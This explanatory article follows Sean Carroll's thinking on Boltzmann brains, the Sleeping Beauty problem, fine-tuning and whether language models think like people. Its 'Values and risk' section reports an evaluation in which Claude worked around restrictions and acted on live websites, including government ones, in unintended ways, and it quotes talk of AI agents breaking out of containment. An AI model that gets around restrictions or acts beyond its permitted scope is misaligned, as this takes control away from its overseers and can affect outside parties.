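Carroll and the physicist Kimberly Boddy have worked on two ways our universe might avoid Boltzmann brains. *Can the Higgs Boson Save Us From the Menace of the Boltzmann Brains?* is about the first, in which empty space decays before any can form. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum would appear and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. But the space between bubbles keeps expanding. Unless about one bubble forms in every region the size of the observable universe within roughly the universe's present age, the old vacuum expands faster than the bubbles can replace it, and brains have unlimited time to form in what remains. Measurements of the Higgs boson allow for decay that fast. At that rate, the chance of a bubble reaching Earth in any given century would be about 1 in 100 million.

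By July 2026 Carroll thought this would be "really, really difficult to pull off", because dark energy already dominates the universe. The energy of empty space could also fade gradually. Some string theorists suspect that a permanent positive cosmological constant is impossible, and there are hints from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies, that dark energy is changing, though Carroll considers them tentative.

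The second escape, which Boddy and Carroll developed with Jason Pollack, leaves the cosmological constant alone and questions whether empty space really fluctuates. In a box of gas at a steady temperature, molecules move around and can fall into an unusual arrangement. An electron in an atom, by contrast, can stay in exactly the same quantum state between measurements, even though its position is uncertain and repeated measurements give different answers. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argue that de Sitter space settles into a similarly unchanging state. A detector placed in it would register particles, but empty space contains no detectors, so nothing happens and no brain forms.

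That conclusion depends on what it means for something to happen in a quantum state. They argued for it within the many-worlds interpretation, where an event happens only if the wave function branches. On another view, discussed by Seth Lloyd, an event happens if it belongs to a suitable set of histories that don't interfere with one another. By that standard, Boltzmann brains appear in almost any cosmology, even in empty space at absolute zero.

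The escape also requires Hilbert space to have infinitely many dimensions. If the number is finite, the state must eventually depart from equilibrium. Some physicists infer from the entropy of de Sitter space, about 10¹²², that the number is finite, around e^(10¹²²). The number could still be infinite if space also has a possible vacuum with no cosmological constant, as string theory may allow. Carroll has a new paper on a finite-dimensional Hilbert space, where this escape isn't available.

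Carroll doesn't think physicists have widely accepted or rejected the argument. He suspects they find the subject embarrassing, and calls this "Boltzmann brain blindness". Jacques Distler provided some evidence of the embarrassment in *Zombies* (2013), where he wrote that he normally wouldn't touch a paper with "Boltzmann brains" in its title with a 10-foot pole, and was making an exception only because Carroll had written a paper and a blog post. But the idea of instability has spread. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes it as potentially a very useful tool for ruling out cosmological models that fit every observation.

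### Sleeping Beauty and the size of the universe

Universe B's many observers also raise the question of whether one's own existence is evidence for a universe with more observers. Philosophers approach this through a puzzle that Elga credits to Arnold Zuboff. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

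"Halfers" answer 1/2, because Beauty would have said 1/2 on Sunday, knew she would wake up, and has learned nothing new. That leaves 1/4 each for Monday and Tuesday after tails. But if the researchers tell her it is Monday, she can rule out Tuesday, and the remaining credences of 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails raise heads to 2/3. This is strange, because the researchers could have waited until after the Monday waking to toss the coin, and she would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin nobody had tossed yet would land heads.

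Elga, a "thirder", argues that once Beauty knows it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. If she knows only that the coin landed tails, she should think the same of Monday and Tuesday. She must therefore give the three possible wakings equal credence, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Carroll gave a simpler argument in a comment on *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014). Over 1,000 weeks with 500 heads and 500 tails, Beauty wakes 1,500 times, and 500 of those wakings follow heads. Halfers answer that this counts each tails toss twice.

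Suppose two cosmologies fit the data equally well and start with a credence of 1/2 each, but one has a million times as many observers as the other, all with experiences like ours. The thirder's rule weights each theory by how many such observers it contains, so our existence alone shifts the odds to a million to one for the larger universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher, who settles a question in cosmology without making any observations. Elga admitted that his view commits him to this result: "I am forced to answer yes, though I don't like it."

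The halfer's rule leaves the odds even at first. But suppose an observer then learns that she lives in a particular region that exists in both universes and contains one millionth of the larger universe's observers. This is like Beauty learning that it is Monday. The observer was certain to be in that region if the universe is small and had a one in a million chance if it is large, so the odds become a million to one for the small universe. Carroll told Elga that there is plenty of presumptuousness on both sides.

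Carroll's own position has two parts. For quantum coins he was a thirder in 2014. In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse*, measuring a particle's spin replaces the coin toss, and both results occur on separate branches. Each waking gets the weight that the Born rule gives to its branch, and Beauty divides by the total:

P(waking) = weight of its branch / sum of the weights of all wakings

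One branch has one waking and the other has two, all with weight 1/2. Dividing by the total weight of 3/2 gives each waking a probability of 1/3. If she instead wakes on only one of the two days in the second branch, chosen by another spin measurement, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These already add up to 1, so the waking in the first branch has probability 1/2 and the halfer is right. Carroll could explain exactly why the two answers differ, but only because every waking is real and belongs to the same quantum universe. This isn't true of the two cosmologies, which are rivals, so at most one of them exists.

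Carroll now favours another rule for comparing rival theories, and is developing it with Isaac Wilkins, a student at Johns Hopkins. Under this rule, a theory should gain credence according to the probability that it produces at least one observer exactly like oneself. Elga tested it on two theories. In the first, one person wakes in either a red or a green room, with equal chances. In the second, one person wakes in a red room and a hundred wake in green ones. Whichever colour someone sees, the second theory was certain to produce a person seeing it, while the first had an even chance. The odds in favour of the second theory therefore double, and they would still double if it had a million green rooms.

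This limits the advantage of large universes, but the limit can be very high. If the smaller cosmology had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing someone with exactly your memories, the larger one would have a chance of about one in a thousand, and the odds would still shift by a factor of a million. The advantage disappears only when both universes are so big that someone with your memories is almost certain to exist in each. The rule also favours universe B, which is certain to contain people with your data, so Carroll can't use it to dismiss Boltzmann brains and needs the argument from instability instead.

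### Fine-tuning and the multiverse

The same reasoning appears in arguments about why the constants of nature allow life. In a solo episode in October 2025, Carroll discussed several numbers that seem unnaturally small, including the cosmological constant, which is about 10⁻¹²⁰ of the value physicists would have guessed. If it were positive and far larger, it would have blown matter apart before galaxies or even atoms could form. He considered an undiscovered physical mechanism, a multiverse, God and luck as possible explanations.

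The multiverse here comes from combining inflation with string theory. Inflation is a burst of rapid expansion in the early universe that may still be going on in some places, and string theory allows the physical constants to vary between regions. This differs from many-worlds, whose branches all have the same constants. Living things can find themselves only in regions where life is possible. The philosopher Philip Goff objects that this is like seeing someone roll a double six and concluding that they must have been rolling for a long time. Carroll replies that a visitor could have walked in on any roll, but nobody could have found themselves in a lifeless universe.

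Carroll takes the argument for God seriously but rejects it. Physical life may need finely tuned constants, but God could attach a mind to a boulder whatever the constants were. Carroll therefore thinks it is evidence against God that our universe has what life needs to arise without supernatural help. He allows that luck may be the explanation, but thinks physicists would be foolish to stop looking for another. They would look for a reason if the muon had turned out to be exactly π times as heavy as the electron.

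The best case for the multiverse is a prediction that Steven Weinberg made in 1987, when most physicists expected the cosmological constant to be zero. Weinberg supposed that it varies from place to place and that all values in the tiny range still allowed by observation are equally common. Where the value is larger, fewer galaxies form, so there are fewer observers. He calculated that a typical observer should find between zero and about ten times as much energy in empty space as in matter. In 1998, astronomers found about three times as much.

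Carroll gives Weinberg full credit for this but doesn't think it settles the matter. The calculation assumes that we are typical of observers throughout the multiverse, including those who measure different constants, and Carroll rejects that kind of assumption in arguments about Boltzmann brains. An infinite multiverse also contains infinitely many observers for each value that allows life, so physicists need a way to compare these infinities before they can say what is typical. They call this the measure problem, and they haven't solved it.

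## Whether language models think as people do

Carroll tried the Sleeping Beauty problem on ChatGPT, which named the puzzle at once and gave both standard answers. He then disguised it with transporter machines, some irrelevant quantum mechanics and a different number of wakings. ChatGPT called the new version a fascinating philosophical question but didn't connect it with Sleeping Beauty. Carroll considered this a "tiny, tiny amount of evidence" that the program was responding to the wording of the problem rather than its structure.

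Carroll (2023) told this story in "AI Thinks Different", a solo episode of Mindscape. He recorded it in November 2023, about a week after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. There was talk at the time that human-like AI was close, which Carroll thought was "extremely wrong". In August 2026 he changed his mind about an important part of the argument.

### The 2023 argument

The episode claims that large language models (LLMs) don't model the world as people do and have no feelings or goals. It also claims that words such as "intelligence" and "values" mislead when people apply them to LLMs, and that it has proved surprisingly easy to build something that sounds like a human without thinking like one.

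Carroll is a physicalist, meaning he believes minds are wholly physical. He therefore saw no obstacle in principle to reproducing human reasoning on a computer, but he thought nobody had done it.

Carroll used "world model" to mean something inside the program that corresponds to how things are, such as the fact that space has three dimensions. He doubted that LLMs have one mainly because of how developers train them. Developers start with random connection strengths and adjust them, over an enormous amount of text, until the network is good at continuing a passage plausibly. They don't train it specifically to represent tables or gravity. A world model might have formed anyway if that was the best way to predict text, but Carroll thought this would be remarkable and saw no evidence for it.

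Listeners disagreed in comments on the episode's page. One pointed out that text contains a lot of information about the world, so a good model of text may have to model some of the world too. Another noted that some people understand black holes even though evolution never selected for that ability. Hussain, Mata and Wulff later argued more generally, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025), that anyone who calls LLMs "just next-token predictors" needs to give further justification. The training goal alone doesn't reveal how a model meets it, so Carroll's argument depended heavily on his tests.

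### A skillet, some primes and a chessboard

Carroll asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself if he picked up a cast-iron skillet with his bare hands, having used it the day before to bake a pizza at 500 degrees Fahrenheit. It wrongly warned him of severe burns, even though the pan had had a day to cool. Carroll thought this happened because people usually write about hot pans to warn each other, and the single word "yesterday" in his question wasn't enough to change the answer.

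His second test is less clear. He asked GPT-4 whether the product of two integers becomes more likely to be prime as the numbers get larger. It answered that a prime is very unlikely and becomes even less likely. Carroll's intended answer was that the chance is always zero, but he admitted that he had forgotten to exclude 1. The product of 1 and a prime is prime. This happens in 8 of the 100 possible pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, but in only 50 of the 10,000 pairs from 1 to 100, or 0.5 percent, so GPT-4's first answer was right. But it also stated, correctly, that two integers above 1 never have a prime product, and then concluded that their product is "almost always" composite and that this becomes more likely as the numbers grow.

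Carroll's favourite test asked whether White or Black would generally win at chess on a torus, a board whose opposite edges join so that a piece can leave at one edge and reappear at the other. GPT-4 discussed first-move advantage and middle-game strategy. Carroll said that White wins immediately, because the kings start next to each other across the joined edge and White's king can take Black's.

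Readers said he was wrong too. Under normal rules nobody captures a king. Black's queen, a bishop and a knight already attack White's king, which has no safe square, so White starts in checkmate. Another reader objected that both kings are in check, so the position is illegal and there is no game to win.

GPT-4 still failed, because there is no middle game on any of these readings. But Carroll picked the wrong winner under the normal rules, even though he can picture a chessboard. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that there is no internal model behind it, and Carroll acknowledged that a right answer is also weak evidence of one, because it is hard to think of a question that nobody has written about.

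To explain how LLMs could be fluent without a world model, Carroll suggested that people may be simpler than they think, or that they are complex but spend most of their time on autopilot.

### Sripada's evidence

Carroll heard a different explanation from Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, in episode 363 of Mindscape (August 2026). Sripada thinks LLMs sound human partly because they have arrived at some of the same ways of thinking as people. He calls them "cognitive cousins" rather than an alien intelligence that produces the same output. Carroll had never given much weight to what AI industry leaders said about this, because they are experts on computers and not on minds, but Sripada studies both. In his introduction, Carroll called him "very persuasive" and said the conversation had shifted his credences "in important ways", though they would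 shift back if the evidence did.

Carroll had been impressed by one piece of evidence that LLMs don't think as people do, which was that they couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry". Sripada replied that text reaches an LLM as tokens, which are often whole words, so it rarely deals with single letters. It is a bit like asking someone to spell a word they have only ever heard. Carroll brought up a newer example. If someone is 500 feet from a car wash and wants their car washed, should they walk or drive? LLMs say to walk, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Sripada admitted that he had been about to say the same.

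He checks whether LLMs show odd effects that psychologists documented in people decades ago and can partly explain, because he doesn't think anyone can settle the question by counting human-looking and inhuman-looking answers. For example, "The horse raced past the barn fell" trips up readers because they take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". (It means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.) LLMs have trouble with such garden-path sentences too, which suggests that they also commit to an interpretation word by word.

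People who hear a list of words remember the first and last best, and recalling one word tends to bring back its neighbours, especially the next one. Sripada says LLMs show all these effects when the list is in their prompt. In visual search, people spot a green L among red Ls immediately. To find it among red Ls and green Ts, they have to combine colour and shape, so they check the items one at a time and take longer when there are more of them. The second task is also harder for models that process images.

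Carroll wondered how a program that writes one word at a time could plan anything. Sripada described research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which a model had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". The researchers looked inside the model and found that it had chosen "rabbit" before writing the words leading up to it.

### Fast and slow thinking in a small model

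Sripada is most excited about the distinction between fast and slow thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. Recognizing John Travolta in a photograph is fast and automatic, while multiplying large numbers is slow and takes effort. Sripada compares fast thinking to an LLM's use of facts stored in its weights, the connection strengths set by training. One such fact is that Michael Jordan plays basketball. He compares slow thinking partly to what the model works out from its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is", the model can use the pattern to predict that a nationality comes next, though its weights may associate Curie more strongly with radium.

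The other part is reasoning written out in steps. Sripada borrowed an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: Julia has two sisters, so how many sisters does her brother Martin have? A model that responds immediately is likely to answer two, but one that first writes out its reasoning can count Julia as well and get three.

Psychologists make the two kinds of thinking compete in the Stroop task, where people see a word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink's colour. Reading is more practised, so it gets in the way. Sripada's laboratory made a version for Gemma 2B, a small model that had learned only to predict the next word. The model normally completes "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is" with "red". The researchers then added a rule that swaps red and blue, so the model had to override its usual answer.

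In *Conflict and Congruency Effects in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Xiaoyang Hu, Sripada and colleagues found one set of pathways in the network that carried the habit and another that carried the rule. They could strengthen the habit with extra training and weaken the rule by making it very long. Weakening the rule hurt performance only when it conflicted with the habit, as Sripada would expect in people. Sripada told Carroll that in 2010 he would have said evolution built the two systems into the brain. He now thinks that learning to predict can produce both.

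This is better evidence than the garden-path sentences, because the researchers changed parts of the mechanism and saw the effects they expected. But it comes from one small model, and a rule about crayons is very different from most of what people mean by thinking.

Sripada also sees a likeness in the basic design. Cognitive scientists have long modelled the mind as a production system, which keeps a description of the current situation and applies if–then rules to it. A tea-making robot might have the rules "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it". If someone drops ice into the kettle, the robot boils the water again without needing a special instruction. The transformer, the design behind most LLMs, works in a similar way. Each layer keeps the description x that it receives and adds a small change:

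new x = x + f(x)

The change f(x) depends on how closely x matches patterns the network has learned, so it acts like a rule that can apply to a greater or lesser degree. Sripada acknowledged that engineers built this structure in and the models didn't discover it. Engineers and psychologists arrived at the same idea, but that doesn't show that prediction leads to human-like thought.

### How close the resemblance is

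Other research supports some of this. People do better on a conflicting Stroop item if the one before it also conflicted, and *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the same in 12 of 13 models. Richard Lewis, who made the general case with Sripada in *Cognitive Convergence* (July 2026), studies which earlier words a transformer attends to as it processes a sentence. Sutton writes in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that these patterns predict how long people look at particular words, though nobody trained the models to do that.

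But models are often much worse than people at the Stroop task itself. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that leading LLMs failed as the list of words got longer. heise's *Stroop effect* reported figures from a study in the journal PNAS Nexus: when words and colours didn't match, accuracy was 60 percent with ten words and under 20 percent with forty. *CogBattery* (2026) compared many models with people directly:

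| | Word and colour match | Word and colour conflict |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% correct | 92.5% correct |
| Models | 92.6% correct | 55.5% correct |

Conflict hurts both people and language models, but people can usually overcome it. The difference was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters, so size seems to help.

*CogBattery* also reports that models recalled an average of 13.5 words after first seeing a list of 16, while people recalled 7.2. Repetition improved people's recall but not the models'. The list stays in the model's prompt, so the model can look back at it, but a person has to remember it. Similar effects of word order in models and people may therefore have different causes.

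There is also some disagreement about where fast and slow thinking in language models come from. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) studied how seeing a word once affects the response to it later, and attributes the split to instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. In its experiments, people's behaviour fell between that of models with and without this tuning. Sripada, however, found his split in a model without instruction tuning.

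Sripada cites the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins to explain why such different systems might converge. They argue that a hard problem, unlike an easy one, has few solutions, so any systems that solve it will tend to look alike inside. If so, more capable models should resemble brains more closely. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared over 600 models with recordings of human brain activity and found that they do. Earlier studies had found that larger language models predict human reading times less well, but *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) showed that the inner layers of large models predict them at least as well as small models do.

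The critic Resnik doubts that the principle works for language, because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to him and others, defending the expectation of convergence but conceding that convergence could be possible in theory and still not happen.

Sripada estimates that a child needs about 100 million words to become fluent and an LLM needs 100 to 300 billion, or 1,000 to 3,000 times as many. He himself calls this difference an embarrassment, though he thinks the two may still end up with similar minds and that a few engineering changes might close the gap. The first point is reasonable, but it means his case is about how finished models work, not how they learn.

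### Feelings and consciousness

Carroll conceded that LLMs have rediscovered human ways of thinking "at least in an important set of ways", but said this was not the same as their being conscious or responsible moral agents.

Sripada's evidence also didn't address Carroll's second claim from 2023, that LLMs have no feelings. Living things have to keep themselves within certain limits to survive, and Carroll thinks hunger, pain and boredom signal that something needs fixing. His students would become annoyed or worried if he stood silently in front of them, but ChatGPT doesn't mind if he opens it and types nothing. A programmer could make it complain after five minutes, but Carroll would call that fake annoyance. He acknowledged that developers could put AIs in robot bodies, let the unsuccessful ones die and let the others pass on their traits. One listener replied that training may already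 create goals, such as sounding smart, much as evolution did.

In the 2026 interview, Sripada argued that a being might deserve moral consideration because it responds to reasons or pursues projects, even if it feels nothing. He also said that in many theories, consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, and that LLMs may be conscious if those theories are right. Carroll brought up the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks being alive may matter to consciousness. As Carroll reads Seth, a brain and an LLM could process information in similar ways and still differ in consciousness because the brain also has a metabolism. Carroll said this was close to his own view, and Sripada said he goes back and forth.

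### Values and risk

Carroll's third claim led him to object to the phrase "value alignment", which AI researchers use for making AI systems' values match people's. A standard example of the danger is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything on Earth into them. Carroll replied that an instruction you can't help following isn't a value. He is a moral constructivist, which means he thinks people build morality by organizing their existing feelings and preferences, and that LLMs have none to start from. If researchers want to stop AI from harming people, he said, they should call that work AI safety.

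Researchers still use the word "values" when writing about language models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses it for what models express in their answers, which changes with the framing of the question and with how long the model reasons. People's stated values also change with framing, so sensitivity to framing doesn't distinguish models from people. Carroll's objection is about where values come from, which answers to questionnaires can't settle.

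Carroll was not very worried about extinction. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of it should outweigh every other concern, pointing out that there is also a tiny chance that AI will save humanity from some other disaster. He wanted governments to concentrate on misinformation, fakes, and AI systems that make mistakes about who gets parole, a job or health insurance. He thought that learning to regulate these would also deal with the extinction risk.

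A listener answered that the risk is a gradual loss of control as AI becomes more capable. That doesn't require human-like values. The paperclip machine is dangerous because it follows an instruction without regard to anything else, so Carroll's point about the word "value" doesn't reduce the danger.

Some evidence now supports the listener. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had acted on live websites, including US government ones, in ways nobody intended. Usually it had met a restriction and worked around it. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Carroll wanted people to work on present harms, and this was one. But rules about fakes or parole decisions wouldn't have prevented it, so his hope that regulating today's harms will also deal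 with the largest ones depends on regulating this kind too.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks people have been too slow to react to advances in AI. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI agents were breaking out of containment and solving major mathematical problems. He objects to people who dismiss each new ability once AI has it. Carroll cheerfully counts himself among the "goalpost movers" about the Turing test, which he thinks LLMs have passed and no longer considers a good test of human-like thinking. But Carroll did change his mind when he saw the kind of evidence he had asked for.

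### Mathematics and physics

In 2023 Carroll also said he wouldn't be surprised if LLMs didn't become good at the insights needed for cutting-edge research on any reasonable timescale, but added, "Or maybe they do, I don't know." He had noticed that when he asked LLMs about dark matter or the cosmological constant, they repeated what people had already said.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson 2026) recounts that days later Anthropic proved that VP and VNP are different, a question of which calculations need enormous numbers of additions and multiplications, and that OpenAI released its own proof the same day. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis but said that Claude "far outpaced me near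 the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Carroll's doubt has turned out to be wrong for mathematics. He had limited it to systems that look for patterns in existing text, and allowed that a hybrid approach might do better. He could say that today's models are such hybrids, because developers also train them by rewarding good results and let them reason at length, but they are still language models.

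Carroll's own examples were from physics, where a proof isn't enough. A theory of dark matter has to be checked against observations of the universe. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, called the mathematical results an achievement, "full stop", but questioned whether AI would soon "solve physics". He pointed out that people had supplied the problems and the history of work on them.

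For the October 2026 AMA, a listener asked Carroll about OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can produce infinite values in a finite time. Real fluids are made of molecules, so the equations presumably stop applying before that happens, and the listener wondered what the proof implies about real fluids. He also asked what it would mean to understand something, rather than just know that it is true, if AI settles deep questions with proofs nobody can fully follow.
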